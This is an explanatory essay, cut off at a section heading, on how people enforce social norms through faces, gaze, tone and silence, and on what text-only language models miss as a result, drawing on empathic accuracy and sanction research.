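# What text-only AI misses of social norms: faces, gestures, tone of voice and multimodal training

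## The claim and the terms it needs

Social norms are shared expectations about how to behave in a kind of situation, and people enforce them by approving and disapproving of one another. They express much of that approval and disapproval through their faces, voices, eyes and the distance they keep. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from writing, and many of their users type to them. This has led to the worry that text-only AI has a "normative gap", meaning that it misses part of what people expect of each other because it never receives the signals that carry the expectation. The phrase is not an established technical term, and it covers complaints that have different causes.

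At a dinner for six, the host is telling a story when one guest takes out a phone and starts scrolling. The host glances at the phone, then at the guest, and falls silent for a couple of seconds. The guest puts the phone away, and the host resumes the story. All the guests, including any who were about to check their own phones, have learned that doing so is unwelcome at this table.

What text loses depends heavily on whether someone wrote the reaction down. A verbatim transcript would include both halves of the story but leave out the phone and the glance, because nobody mentioned them. A careful transcriber might add "(pause)", but most readers would think the host was searching for a word. If the guest wrote to a friend that night, "got my phone out during her story and she gave me SUCH a look," that message would also be only text, yet it would keep nearly everything that matters.

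### Norms and sanctions

McDonald and Crandall (2015), in *Social norms and social influence*, define a social norm as "an expectation about appropriate behavior that occurs in a group context". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, required or forbidden, and adds that social sanctions sustain the resulting behaviour. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, include enforcement in the definition itself, calling a behaviour normative when a "generically scoped conventional pattern of sanctioning" encourages it or discourages the alternative.

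A pattern is conventional if people reproduce it because others have done it before. It has generic scope if it holds across a large group of people who are mostly strangers. A family's private custom, such as expecting everyone to wash their hands on coming indoors, has narrow scope, so it does not count as a norm on this account. The guest has broken a norm if strangers across a whole society would react to phones as the host did, but only a house rule if she alone objects.

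A sanction, in the same glossary, is any utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval, which covers far more than the fines and embargoes the word usually brings to mind. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) gives a range from imprisonment to "smiles, frowns, and gossip", and the host's glance is at the mild end of it. According to McDonald and Crandall, people typically respond to deviation first with communication meant to restore conformity. If that fails and the norm is important, the person who deviated loses status or is excluded.

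Leibo and colleagues also give a formal test for when a signal works as a sanction on somebody. They treat a person as completing patterns from memory, much as a language model completes text. Add to that memory *m* an episode in which someone did *a* and someone else responded with the signal *s*. The person is sensitive to *s* if the addition makes *a* less likely, which in simplified notation is

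p(*a* | *m* + *s*) < p(*a* | *m*).

On this account, a sanction can also change the behaviour of people other than the one who got the look. These include the other guests at the dinner and the friend who received the message, since hearing about a sanction in gossip is enough. This helps anything that learns from text, because writing is full of gossip, but the bare transcript adds no *s* to anyone's memory.

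Convention determines which acts count as disapproval. People may laugh nervously, complain, or say nothing and tell a third party afterwards. Leibo and colleagues describe how the anthropologist Jean Briggs, living with Inuit people in northern Canada, misunderstood repeated warnings against public displays of emotion until her hosts had to resort to stronger and stronger sanctions. Briggs could see and hear her hosts but still misunderstood them, and a model can likewise have access to a signal without being able to read it.

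### What people do, what they approve of, and what they cannot put into words

A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do, and an injunctive norm is what most of them approve of. The two are easy to confuse because they usually coincide. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguished them with an experiment on littering. It observed 139 people returning to their cars in a hospital parking garage, where each found a handbill under the windscreen wiper and no bin nearby. When the experimenters had covered the floor with rubbish, 41% dropped the handbill, compared with 11% when they had cleaned it. The difference grew when a confederate drew attention to the floor by dropping a handbill: 54% littered in the dirty garage and 6% in the clean one, against 32% and 14% when the confederate merely walked past. (The fall from 14% to 6% was not statistically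 significant on its own.) Disapproval of littering was widespread in the society throughout, but the state of the floor gave drivers different visible evidence of what others did.

Reactions are the more natural evidence for an injunctive norm. To show three-year-olds what a group approved of, Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker (2014), in *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children*, filmed four adults responding to a fifth adult's action with approving, disapproving or neutral emotion, gestures and comments. The children mostly copied what the four adults had done themselves, however the four had reacted to the fifth. So a frown is one of several sources of evidence about a norm, and a learner may give it less weight than what the majority does. At the dinner, the five phones kept out of sight are also evidence of the norm.

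Leibo and colleagues call a norm implicit if nobody can state it in a standardised way that the whole community shares, such as how close to stand to a conversation partner. If asked for the right distance, some people will give different figures and others will show it with their hands, but they largely agree on who is standing too close. Leibo and colleagues cite a 1982 experiment by Sussman and Rosenfeld in which Japanese participants sat farther apart in conversation than Venezuelans did, with Americans in between. Similarly, in a tipping culture, leaving nothing is clearly wrong, but no agreed formula gives the right amount for a particular waiter on a particular night.

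An implicit norm is therefore different from an unspoken one. "No phones at the table" is easy to put into words, so by this definition it is explicit, even if nobody at the dinner says it. The finer details have no standard wording, such as how long someone may look at the screen, or whether a message from the babysitter is an excuse. The distinction is not always clear. Leibo and colleagues give driving 75 miles an hour on a road with a posted limit of 65 as another example of an implicit norm, yet it is easy to state as "everyone here drives 75". Implicit norms can also appear in text. Sussman and Rosenfeld's comparison of seating distances, for example, describes a norm that ordinary speakers cannot state.

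### The channels a transcript drops

Nonverbal signals are the information people convey apart from their words. Hall, Horgan and Murphy (2019), in *Nonverbal Communication*, list face, voice, body, touch and interpersonal space among the channels. It is useful to separate gaze and timing as well, since the dinner scene turns on them:

- Face: a frown.
- Gaze: the host's glance at the phone.
- Gesture and posture: leaning towards the person who is speaking.
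- Touch: a pat on the arm.
- Distance: talking to someone from the doorway when there is a chair beside them.
- Voice, or paralanguage (how a person says something, including pitch, loudness, pace, sighs and laughter): speaking too loudly to an elderly patient.
- Timing: a delay before "yes".

Several of these examples come from *A Model for Effective Nonverbal Communication between Nurses and Older Patients*, a study that adds two channels: physical appearance (how nurses dress for work) and the use of objects. Some nurses held up a bottle or the medication itself to show patients who did not speak their language that it was time for their tablets. People can also communicate through objects in other settings, such as by leaving a phone on a dinner table.

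The signals can be very small. Mathur, Liang and Morency (2024), in *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents*, cite evidence that a pause 100 milliseconds longer than a speaker's norm can indicate reluctance, where a shorter one would indicate eagerness. The pause is meaningful only relative to the speaker's usual pace, so a list of channels can't give each signal a fixed meaning. Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli (2023), in *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, reject the popular belief that people communicate in a decodable body language, and the belief that each person has a stable personal space. A system that received every channel at the dinner could still be wrong about the host, who may have fallen silent because she smelled something burning.

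### How developers make a language model

Developers begin by collecting an enormous body of text and cutting it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a run of tokens and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. A training algorithm checks this against the token that did come next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the right answer would have been slightly more probable. Over the whole collection, training pushes down the sum of

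−log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where x_t is the token at position t. Norms appear nowhere in this formula. But consider a story that reads "He checked his phone while she was talking, and she". Predicting the next words well takes some grip on how people respond to being ignored. Norms enter as a by-product of prediction, to the extent that writers put them on the page.

A second stage uses human judgement. In the standard method, raters choose the better of two replies to the same request. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. Many developers now replace some of the human ratings with ratings by other models or with automatic checks. A rating is a sanction in the sense above because it conveys approval, but it carries little detail. The rater judges a finished text from outside the situation,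 and if she winced at the opening line but chose that reply anyway, the data will include only her choice.

A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. A user's messages shape the replies in that conversation, but they change the model only if the developer collects them and trains the model on them.

A multimodal model takes images, video or audio as input as well as text. One common design adds components that turn patches of an image or short slices of sound into the same kind of numerical representation that the model uses for tokens, so that it can predict text from all of them together. Developers can then train the model on footage of people reacting to each other, and users can show it a scene they would otherwise have to describe. Both kinds of input still leave things out. In *Beyond words*, a study of medical teaching over video calls, the ten lecturers were visible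 only from the chest up, and no camera transmits touch. Training data is also limited in other ways. Mathur and colleagues, reviewing work on socially intelligent AI, found that much of the progress had been made with data without physical or social context, synthetic data, and interactions under laboratory control.

Most leading assistants in 2026 accept images and many accept speech, so "text-only" now describes how people train or use a model more than it describes a type of product. Someone who types a question to a multimodal assistant gives it only text. Someone who speaks to an assistant in effect does the same if the system transcribes the speech and gives the model only the transcript.

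### Three gaps

The claim divides into a training gap, an input gap and a feedback gap, though these labels aren't standard either. Any of the three can exist without the other two.

The training gap consists of norms and reactions that are absent from the data a model learned from. Imagine that an assistant with a camera and a microphone sits on the host's sideboard, and everyone has agreed that the developer may train on the recording. In this community, guests leave their phones in a basket by the door, so the offence was having a phone in a pocket at all. If no text or footage in the training data shows this custom, the assistant can detect the glance and still get its cause wrong, perhaps by treating the scrolling as the whole problem. Data from that community would fix this, and written accounts might work as well as video. If the basket is one family's habit, no realistic collection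 of data will include it, and the assistant, like a human stranger, will need someone to explain the rule.

A training gap is much less plausible for the ordinary rule about phones. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports the finding given in its title, although *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that models misjudge enforcement, with a bias towards action where people most often do nothing.

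The input gap is the set of signals that a model does not receive in a given conversation. On the way home the guest types, "Lovely evening, but the host went quiet in the middle of a story. Is she annoyed with me?" The guest does not mention the phone because they never connected it with the silence. The model's training may cover table manners thoroughly, and the developer may later train on the guest's rating of the answer. Neither helps with tonight's question, because the message leaves out the decisive fact. Video of the table would supply that fact, but it would be far easier for the assistant to ask what the guest was doing just before the silence.

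The feedback gap consists of human reactions to a model's own behaviour that never reach its training. In this case the assistant on the guest's phone, rather than the guest, interrupts the host's story to correct a date, and the host looks at the phone and falls silent. An assistant with a camera, a microphone and training data rich in scenes of people interrupting their hosts may respond well on the spot and apologise. But if the host's reaction never reaches training, it can't change the weights, and the same model can interrupt another host tomorrow. A thumbs-down button would rarely capture the reaction, because the host is unlikely to press a button on a guest's phone. Closing the gap requires a way to use such reactions in later training, and the consent of hosts who may never have agreed to use the product. More recordings of human dinners would be a doubtful substitute, because people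 may not expect the same behaviour from a talking phone as from a guest.

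## How much the face, voice and body add to the words

The popular statistic that 93% of communication is nonverbal comes from two experiments that the psychologist Albert Mehrabian published in 1967, neither of which measured communication in general. The statistic attributes 55% of communication to the face or body, 38% to the tone of voice and 7% to the words. If it were right, a language model reading a transcript would have about 7% of what the speakers conveyed.

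*How Much Social Meaning Is Nonverbal?*, a short teaching summary, describes both. Mehrabian and Morton Wiener recorded two speakers saying single words that were positive ("honey", "thanks", "dear"), neutral ("maybe", "really", "oh") or negative ("don't", "brute", "terrible"), each in a liking, a neutral and a disliking tone. Listeners rated the speaker's attitude to an imaginary addressee. In most of the recordings the word and the tone clashed, and listeners who were free to use both went mainly by the tone. In the second experiment, with Susan Ferris, the only word was "maybe". Participants heard it in the three tones while looking at photographs of positive, neutral or negative faces, and the face influenced their ratings more than the voice did. Mehrabian then proposed that an impression of someone's attitude is a weighted sum:

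impression = 0.07 × words + 0.38 × voice + 0.55 × face.

The second experiment used the same word throughout, so it can't compare the effect of words with that of faces. Neither experiment used spoken sentences. The weights also describe only what influenced the listeners. Their judgments couldn't be right or wrong, because a speaker who says "terrible" warmly on request has no real attitude to detect. *Non-verbal Communication Statistics Wrong*, a handout from the US emergency management agency FEMA, quotes Mehrabian calling it absurd to suppose that words make up only 7% of every message. He gave the example of telling someone which drawer an eraser is in.

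When a speaker's words and tone conflict over whether the speaker likes something, listeners tend to believe the tone. This narrower finding still holds, and it is relevant to social norms because it explains why "fine, go ahead" can be a refusal.

### Taking the channels away one at a time

Later experiments included a way to check whether observers were right. They measured empathic accuracy, which is how well one person infers what another is thinking or feeling. Typically, researchers film people in conversation, then have them watch the recording and report what they were thinking or feeling at particular moments. Strangers try to guess those reports with some of the channels missing.

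Gesn and Ickes (1999), in *The Development of Meaning Contexts for Empathic Accuracy*, compared full video, sound alone, and video with the sound filtered so that observers could hear the tone but not make out the words. Observers did about equally well with full video and with sound alone, and far worse without the words. But electronic filtering distorts the voice and is irritating to listen to, which may itself have hurt accuracy. The experiment also had no group that received only the words, the condition closest to text chat.

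Hall and Schmid Mast (2007), in *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, added that group. They filmed pairs of students arguing over which films of the past ten years had been the most influential, with $2 for whoever got more of their own choices onto the joint list. The students then reviewed the recording and wrote down thoughts and feelings they remembered having, such as "Why am I doing this?" and "beaten". The researchers cut 16 excerpts of about half a minute from the recordings and presented them to 197 other students as full video, sound alone, a verbatim transcript or silent video. Two coders gave each guess about a thought or feeling up to two points for its similarity to the original report. For example, "calm, just listening; no emotion" earned one point when the answer was "BORED!"

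Of these observers, 72 had the standard instruction to infer both thoughts and feelings. They averaged 9.06 points out of 32 with full video, 8.86 with sound only, 6.12 with the transcript and 4.15 with silent video. Shuffling the answers of a sample of observers gave an estimated chance score of 1.89. Observers who read the words did much better than chance but much worse than those who heard them, and even those with full video earned less than a third of the points. The transcript's lead over silent video was not statistically significant, and it was smaller still when observers had to infer only feelings (6.38 against 5.38).

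These results may be biased, because the people in the films reported their thoughts in words after hearing themselves speak again. Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2009), in *Unpacking the Informational Bases of Empathic Accuracy*, used a slider instead of written answers. Eleven people talked on camera about emotional events in their lives, then moved the slider to show how positive or negative they had felt from moment to moment. The 93 observers used the same slider to track how they thought the speaker felt. The average correlation between the two sets of ratings was .47 with sound and picture, .31 with sound alone and .21 with picture alone. In the earlier experiments, people did about as well with sound alone, which includes the voice, as with sound and picture, but Hall and Schmid Mast's transcript readers did significantly worse than the people who watched the video. Zaki and colleagues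 do not make this distinction when they describe those experiments as showing that verbal information alone does about as well as words and picture together.

Kraus (2017), in *Voice-Only Communication Enhances Empathic Accuracy*, went further and argued that seeing the speaker makes people worse at judging emotions. In five experiments with 1,772 participants, he measured the average gap between the emotions people reported and the emotions others attributed to them, so a smaller gap means greater accuracy. In one experiment, pairs of strangers talked about films and food with the lights on and in complete darkness, and the gap was 1.05 in the dark and 1.15 in the light. In another, strangers talked about work over Zoom, and the gap was 1.10 with the camera off and 1.24 with it on. Kraus attributes this to the face drawing attention away from the voice, which people find harder to control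 than their faces.

His last experiment is the most relevant to text. Observers judged recordings of friends teasing each other over invented nicknames such as "Attention Deficit". Those who heard only a flat synthetic voice read the transcript did worst, even worse than those who watched silent video.

| Study | Measure | Words without the voice | Words and voice | Silent picture | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
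| Hall and Schmid Mast | Points out of 32 | 6.12 | 8.86 | 4.15 | 9.06 |
| Zaki and colleagues | Correlation | not tested | .31 | .21 | .47 |
| Kraus, fifth experiment | Average gap (lower is better) | 2.97 | 2.41 | 2.73 | 2.54 |

Studies disagree about whether seeing a speaker helps people who can already hear them judge the speaker's feelings. Adding the picture clearly improved accuracy in Zaki and colleagues' experiment, made no detectable difference in Hall and Schmid Mast's, and slightly reduced accuracy in Kraus's. None of these results is secure. Hall and Schmid Mast had only 13 people in the sound-only group with the standard instruction, and Zaki and colleagues took their sound-and-picture group from an earlier study. On Kraus's measure, an observer who rates every emotion cautiously can come close on average without telling one feeling from another. A profile correlation doesn't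 reward this, because it measures whether the observer got the pattern of stronger and weaker emotions right. In an exploratory analysis that pooled all five experiments, Kraus found that people who only heard the voice still did better on this measure.

Removing the voice from the words, by contrast, hurt performance substantially in both studies that tried it. The studies differ on how the words alone compare with a silent picture, possibly because they used different material. Teasing consists of insults that the tone makes affectionate, so it is close to the worst case for a transcript. A monotone machine reading may also be worse than written text, because listeners can mistake the flat tone for boredom or hostility.

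*It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, a 2021 review, concludes that words are consistently the main source of empathic accuracy. But the people in the recordings it covers were talking, usually about what the observers had to judge. Archer and Akert's *Words and Everything Else* (1977) used scenes in which the words revealed little about the relationship between the people shown, and asked about that relationship, such as which of two people had authority over the other. Transcripts did not help at all. Silent disapproval of a guest's phone use is more like those scenes than like a student arguing about films. No single percentage can describe the value of words, because it depends on whether anyone is talking about the matter in question.

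### What writers put in place of a voice

People who write to each other know that their tone may be lost, but they underestimate how much of it is. In *Egocentrism Over E-Mail*, Kruger, Epley and colleagues (2005) had participants convey sarcastic and serious statements to a partner by either voice or email. Senders in both conditions expected their partners to identify the tone about 78% of the time. Partners identified it 73% of the time by voice and 56% by email, where guessing would give 50%. Kruger and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to writers hearing the intended tone in their heads as they type. In support of this, senders became less overconfident after reading their messages aloud in the opposite tone.

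Writers have ways of putting the tone back. Muthu Kumar and Jaidka, in *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), sorted the ones they found in social media posts by the bodily signal each replaces. Emoji and actions between asterisks, such as a hug or a squint, replace faces, gestures and touch. Capitals and repeated punctuation replace loudness. Stretched spellings ("soooo") replace pitch and drawn-out vowels, and "ugh" and "hmmm" spell out noises. Writers have to decide to type these cues, so the cues almost never reveal a reaction the writer wanted to hide, as an involuntary wince can.

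To test whether the substitutes work, Muthu Kumar and Jaidka took posts from Vent, a site where people label each post with the emotion they are feeling. They showed 32 posts to each of 513 users of X, with the cues either left in or stripped out, and asked which emotion the writer had meant. With literal posts, the cues raised the average score by 1.32 correct answers out of 8, or 16.5 percentage points. With sarcastic posts they raised it by 0.92, or 11.5 points. (A language model made the first classification of posts as sarcastic and two researchers checked it, so the writers themselves never confirmed that they were being sarcastic.)

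The paper's discussion nevertheless claims that cues reduce accuracy when a post is sarcastic. This is based on a statistical model in which the odds of a correct answer were about half as high for sarcastic posts with cues as for literal posts without them. But those posts differ in both sarcasm and cues, so sarcasm alone could account for the whole drop. The model's estimate for sarcastic posts without cues is too imprecise to show whether it does. The direct comparison suggests that cues help with sarcasm too, though less, and that they don't make readers feel any surer. Readers chose "uncertain" far more often for sarcastic posts than for literal ones, with or without cues.

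Focus groups with 25 frequent users of X suggest why. One participant saw strong feeling in a post that thanked FedEx in capitals with a row of emoji, while another said "I'd use that many emojis mostly if I were being sarcastic lol." Participants also drew conclusions from missing cues. They decided a post about a crush talking to another girl wasn't angry, because an angry writer would have used capitals, and they took flat punctuation in a self-critical post as a sign that the writer meant it. When unsure, they tended to read a post as more negative than the writer had labelled it, so a plain typed "ok" can come across as unintended disapproval.

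These conventions are text, so they appear in a language model's training data and in users' messages. They narrow the input gap for people who use them, but help little when people write to an assistant as if filling in a form. They also don't convey reactions the writer didn't notice having.

### What a listener does while someone is speaking

Listeners also send signals while the other person is still talking. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that a speaker needs evidence that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. Listeners provide it by nodding, saying "mm" or "uh-huh", or continuing to look attentive. If the evidence is missing, or the listener frowns, the speaker can rephrase mid-sentence.

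*Listeners as Co-Narrators* (Bavelas, Coates and Johnson, 2000) showed how much speakers depend on their listeners' responses. In 63 pairs of strangers, one person told the other about a close call they had had. The researchers distinguished generic responses, such as nodding or "mhm", which would fit almost any story, from specific ones, such as wincing when the car begins to skid. They distracted some of the listeners, for example by having them count the words that began with "t". These listeners gave fewer responses, especially specific ones. Their narrators had the same kind of material as the others but told their stories worse, most of all at what should have been the dramatic ending.

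This kind of feedback requires two people to send signals at the same time, and each to receive them as they are produced. Clark and Brennan list these among the features that distinguish one medium from another. Face-to-face conversation and the telephone have both, although the telephone doesn't carry nods. Email has neither, but it lets people revise a message before sending it and reread it afterwards. Chat is faster than email, but the other person still can't react to a message until the writer has finished and sent it. Typing in short bursts makes the gaps smaller without removing them. The three dots in a messaging app show that someone is writing, but not how they took the last message.

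The same applies to a typed exchange with an AI assistant. The assistant receives nothing until the user presses send, and it can't adjust its answer if the user raises an eyebrow partway through. The user can stop the answer or complain afterwards, but only once the assistant has written something tactless.

Mid-sentence feedback can also hide a norm from anyone who later reads the transcript. Suppose a man begins a joke about divorce, sees a friend stiffen, and turns it into a joke about lawyers. The friend's disapproval (a sanction, in the sense given earlier) prevents the offence, so the transcript contains only a joke about lawyers.

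### What a face is evidence of

Video can show that someone stiffened or scowled, but not what the movement meant. This is true even of the emotions that supposedly have the clearest facial expressions. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence that people scowl in anger, smile in happiness, pout in sadness and so on. It found that people make the expected face more often than chance would predict, but not often enough for it to be a reliable sign of the emotion. In the studies reviewed, angry adults scowled less than about 30% of the time. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have heard a bad joke, and the patterns vary across cultures and situations.

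Whoever sees a scowl has to reason backwards, from the face to the feeling, and that is harder than those figures suggest. Suppose that people scowl 30% of the time when angry and 10% of the time when not, and that the person across the table is angry on one occasion in twenty. (Only the first of these numbers has any basis in research.) The probability that a scowl means anger is then

(0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.14.

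The scowl nearly triples the probability of anger, so it is evidence, but an observer who concludes from it that the person is angry will still be wrong six times out of seven. If the observer also knows that someone has just insulted the person, the starting probability is much higher and the same scowl becomes convincing. The conclusion depends mostly on what the observer knows about the situation, which words can often convey.

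Defenders of basic emotion theory, which holds that some emotions have characteristic expressions shared across cultures, reply that such reviews test an outdated version of it. In *Mapping the Passions*, Cowen, Sauter and colleagues (2019) argue that six emotions with one facial pose each are too few. They say people express more than twenty states through combinations of face, voice, gaze, posture and touch that vary from one occasion to the next. This is a fair objection to experiments that look only for a textbook scowl, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any behaviour can count as a variant of some expression. Their account also gives little support for reading emotions from a single frame of a face, since the face is only part of the expression.

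Hall and Schmid Mast offer one reason nonverbal signals looked so strong in older research. Studies that report high accuracy have typically used expressions that were posed or selected because they were easy to judge, and expressions in ordinary conversation are harder to read.

Some expressions are also more informative than others. In Zaki and colleagues' recordings, people who described themselves as emotionally expressive showed more intense facial and bodily signs than others when they talked about bad experiences, and observers watching without sound judged their feelings more accurately. Neither difference appeared when speakers talked about good experiences. Zaki and colleagues explain this by display rules, a culture's rules about which emotions people may show. Nearly everyone smiles when the occasion calls for it, so a smile is weak evidence of pleasure, while people who show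 a negative emotion have usually done so despite some pressure to hide it. The evidence is only suggestive because there were just eleven speakers. If it holds, an onlooker can learn more from a frown at a guest's behaviour than from a smile, but people in polite company will mostly smile.

Someone who recognises expressions well may still be poor at inferring the thoughts and feelings behind them. Flykt, Dewari and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion recognition accuracy only weakly predicts empathic accuracy in a standard paradigm*, tested how well 101 people recognised emotional expressions, then asked them what four narrators had been thinking and feeling while describing a negative event. Their scores on the two tasks were only weakly related.

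## How people enforce norms without words

People can enforce a norm from start to finish without speaking. Suppose a man in the quiet carriage of a train takes a phone call on loudspeaker. The woman opposite notices and judges it a breach. She feels anger, disgust or contempt, and either shows it with a sigh and a long look or moves to another seat. If the man notices, he may feel guilty or embarrassed and end the call with an apologetic grimace. He may instead turn up the volume or take the call to the next carriage.

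The process can fail at any point. The woman may decide he has an emergency. He may never look up, or he may see her expression and assume she is annoyed about the delay. Either way, her look would not count as a sanction on him under Leibo and colleagues' test. Speech is more reliable because "this is the quiet carriage" states the rule, and he can hear it while staring out of the window. Gossip doesn't require him to notice anything, since it also affects other people.

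### What people do in daily life

Most research on punishment has taken place in laboratories, often with strangers who pay to reduce each other's winnings. Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, instead sent 257 adults in the Netherlands a short survey every evening for two weeks. Participants reported whether anyone had done something that day which they thought was wrong, either to them or to someone else. They reported at least one breach in 43% of the surveys they completed. (The total number of reports is 1,507 in the abstract and 1,468 in the methods section.) They also answered yes or no to three statements about whether they had confronted the offender, told someone else about it in the offender's absence, and avoided contact with the offender. One to two weeks later, they reported in a follow-up survey what they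 had done in the days after the breach.

| Response | Same day, all breaches | Same day, participant present at the breach | Following days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 44.1% | 45.9% | 45.4% |
| Confrontation | 35.4% | 42.6% | 24.9% |
| Avoidance | 34.8% | 37.4% | 27.9% |

The same-day percentages add up to more than 100 because people could respond to one breach in several ways. Gossip was the most common response overall, but participants who were there when the breach happened were about as likely to confront the offender as to gossip.

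The odds of confrontation were almost three times as high when the participant was the victim rather than an observer. Victims and observers felt similarly inclined to punish, so they differed in whether they acted on it. Participants also confronted offenders more often when they had more power in the situation and when they valued the offender more, measured by how much money they would give up for the offender to receive €10. They gossiped about and avoided the offender more when they had less power, valued the offender less, or considered the breach more serious. They also confronted offenders less over more serious breaches. (This last result contradicts a sentence in the paper's discussion, according to which serious breaches attract more direct punishment.) Anger was associated with more of all three responses, and disgust with gossip and avoidance rather than confrontation.

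Molho and colleagues conclude that people weigh the benefit of changing someone's behaviour against the risk of retaliation. This fits the pattern, but the study can't establish cause because participants rated the seriousness of a breach and reported their response in the same survey. Someone who has avoided a colleague over an offence may remember it as worse than it was.

The study did not record nonverbal disapproval separately. Its instructions described confrontation as any behaviour in the offender's presence in response to the breach, but the examples were arguing with the person and physically stopping them. A participant who had glared at someone could reasonably have answered either yes or no. Avoidance is mostly nonverbal, although it also covers leaving a message unanswered. Participants reported their emotions by saying how well photographs of angry, disgusted, frightened, sad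 and happy people matched their feelings, but the survey had no item on whether they had made such a face at the offender.

### Which responses people consider appropriate

Norms also govern whether the woman on the train should react at all. Researchers call these norms about how to enforce norms "metanorms". *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 22,863 people, students and non-students, about ten scenarios, such as someone listening to music on headphones at a funeral. Participants rated how appropriate the behaviour was, then rated four possible responses: making an angry remark, talking to someone else about the person, avoiding the person in future, and doing nothing.

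On a scale from 0 to 5, the average ratings were 2.67 for doing nothing, 2.61 for the angry remark, 2.40 for gossip and 2.02 for avoidance. These figures adjust for how inappropriate people in each country considered the breach. Doing nothing rated highest in 31 countries and the angry remark in the other 26. Most of the breaches were minor, and people approved less of doing nothing when they thought the behaviour was worse.

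Countries also differed in which sanctions they preferred. Where people approved more of gossip, they approved less of avoidance and physical confrontation (correlations of −0.57 and −0.72 across countries, respectively). In countries with higher median incomes, approval of gossip was higher and approval of avoidance and confrontation was lower. Part of this trade-off may come from the method, because the researchers standardised each participant's ratings, so rating one response higher lowers the others. Still, where people approved more of a response, they also reported using it more.

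The same survey asked participants to tick the emotions each breach made them feel. *Anger and disgust shape judgments of social sanctions across cultures* (Andersson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2024) analysed the answers of 17,774 people in 56 countries. A common theory is that anger makes people approach an offender and disgust makes them keep away. The answers supported the claim about anger, which predicted approval of confrontation better than disgust did in all but two countries. Support for the claim about disgust was weak, because disgust predicted approval of avoidance better than anger did in 32 countries and less well in 24. Neither emotion strongly predicted approval of gossip.

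This differs somewhat from the Dutch diaries, in which people who felt more disgust leaned towards gossip and avoidance. The diary keepers recorded what they did about breaches they had encountered, while survey respondents judged what would be appropriate in mild, hypothetical ones. People can avoid someone even when they think avoidance is inappropriate.

A smaller experiment made people choose a single response. Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, gave 314 adults in Quebec, nearly all of them women, short descriptions of breaches such as swearing at a children's daycare centre. At the start, they chose to do nothing 73% of the time, to talk negatively about the person 12%, to make a derogatory remark 10% and to avoid the person in future 5%. (They later shifted towards whichever punishment they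 had seen other people choose.)

The high figures for "doing nothing" in both the Quebec experiment and the 57-country survey may include a good deal of silent disapproval. A participant who would have stared at the swearing parent until he stopped had no option for that, and would probably have chosen to do nothing.

### On the receiving end

A face on its own can make people feel that they have done something wrong. In *Social Cuing of Guilt by Anger and of Shame by Disgust*, Giner-Sorolla and Espinosa (2011) asked 86 students in the United Kingdom and 70 in Spain to imagine walking into a room in their dormitory and finding people looking at them. The students saw three faces on a screen, either all angry or all disgusted. In both countries, they said they would feel more guilt at the angry faces and more shame at the disgusted ones.

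The scenario didn't mention any misdeed. When the students rated how likely they were to have done various things, they gave higher ratings to harming someone or taking an unfair advantage if the faces were angry, and to breaking a rule about hygiene or food if the faces were disgusted. So the expression conveyed something about the kind of norm, but far too little to identify the norm itself. A man who sees a disgusted face across a dinner table still has to work out whether the reaction was to his belching or to his touching the shared food.

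The experiment probably overstates the effect of faces, because the expressions were posed at full intensity and participants only imagined the encounter. Participants also rated only guilt and shame, so we can't tell how many would mainly have felt puzzled, frightened or angry in return. Giner-Sorolla and Espinosa suggest that contempt, like disgust, condemns the person more than the act, but they didn't test contemptuous faces. The Dutch diary study didn't measure contempt either, so the evidence for contempt as a separate sanction is weaker than for anger or disgust.

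People who feel disapproval don't always comply. *On the social influence of emotions in groups* (Heerdink, van Kleef and colleagues, 2013) reports five studies of people whose opinion differed from the rest of their group's. The studies had between 64 and 115 participants each, according to *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*. Dissenters felt rejected when the majority responded with anger and accepted when it responded with happiness.

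People who felt rejected by a group's anger tended to leave if another group was available and to conform if not. Anger created pressure to conform in situations people saw as cooperative, but not in competitive ones. In one study, people on the margins of a group conformed more after an angry reaction than after a happy one, and the effect lasted at least three weeks. People who were typical of the group showed no such difference. In another study, members who received an angry reaction contributed less to a shared task than those who received a neutral or happy one. So anger is most likely to produce conformity in newcomers who have no other group to join. It may also drive away people who do have another group, or lead members to put in less effort.

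Anger can have these effects even when people can't see each other. *Emotional reactions to deviance in groups* (Heerdink, van Kleef and colleagues, 2015) describes two later experiments in which researchers told students they were in an online discussion about whether their course should use more journal articles or more books. A computer program played the other members, who all disagreed with the participant. Some of their typed statements were neutral or mildly friendly, while others called things "ridiculous" or ended with an angry emoticon. Each additional angry statement increased the participant's feeling of rejection by about 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. The effect is small, perhaps partly because participants missed some of the anger. For each angry member added, they reported seeing only about half an angry member more on average.

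The effect on behaviour was less consistent. In the first experiment, each angry statement raised the odds of the participant voting with the group by about a third, but participants who felt more rejected were, if anything, less likely to do so. In the second, the number of angry statements made no detectable difference to the vote, and participants who felt more rejected were again less likely to vote with the group. An exploratory analysis found an exception among those who disagreed only mildly and believed the others would see their vote. Heerdink and colleagues take this to mean that people conform to regain acceptance, which a secret vote would do little to achieve. This explanation is reasonable but needs a new test, because they found the pattern after their original prediction had failed.

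### Silent exclusion

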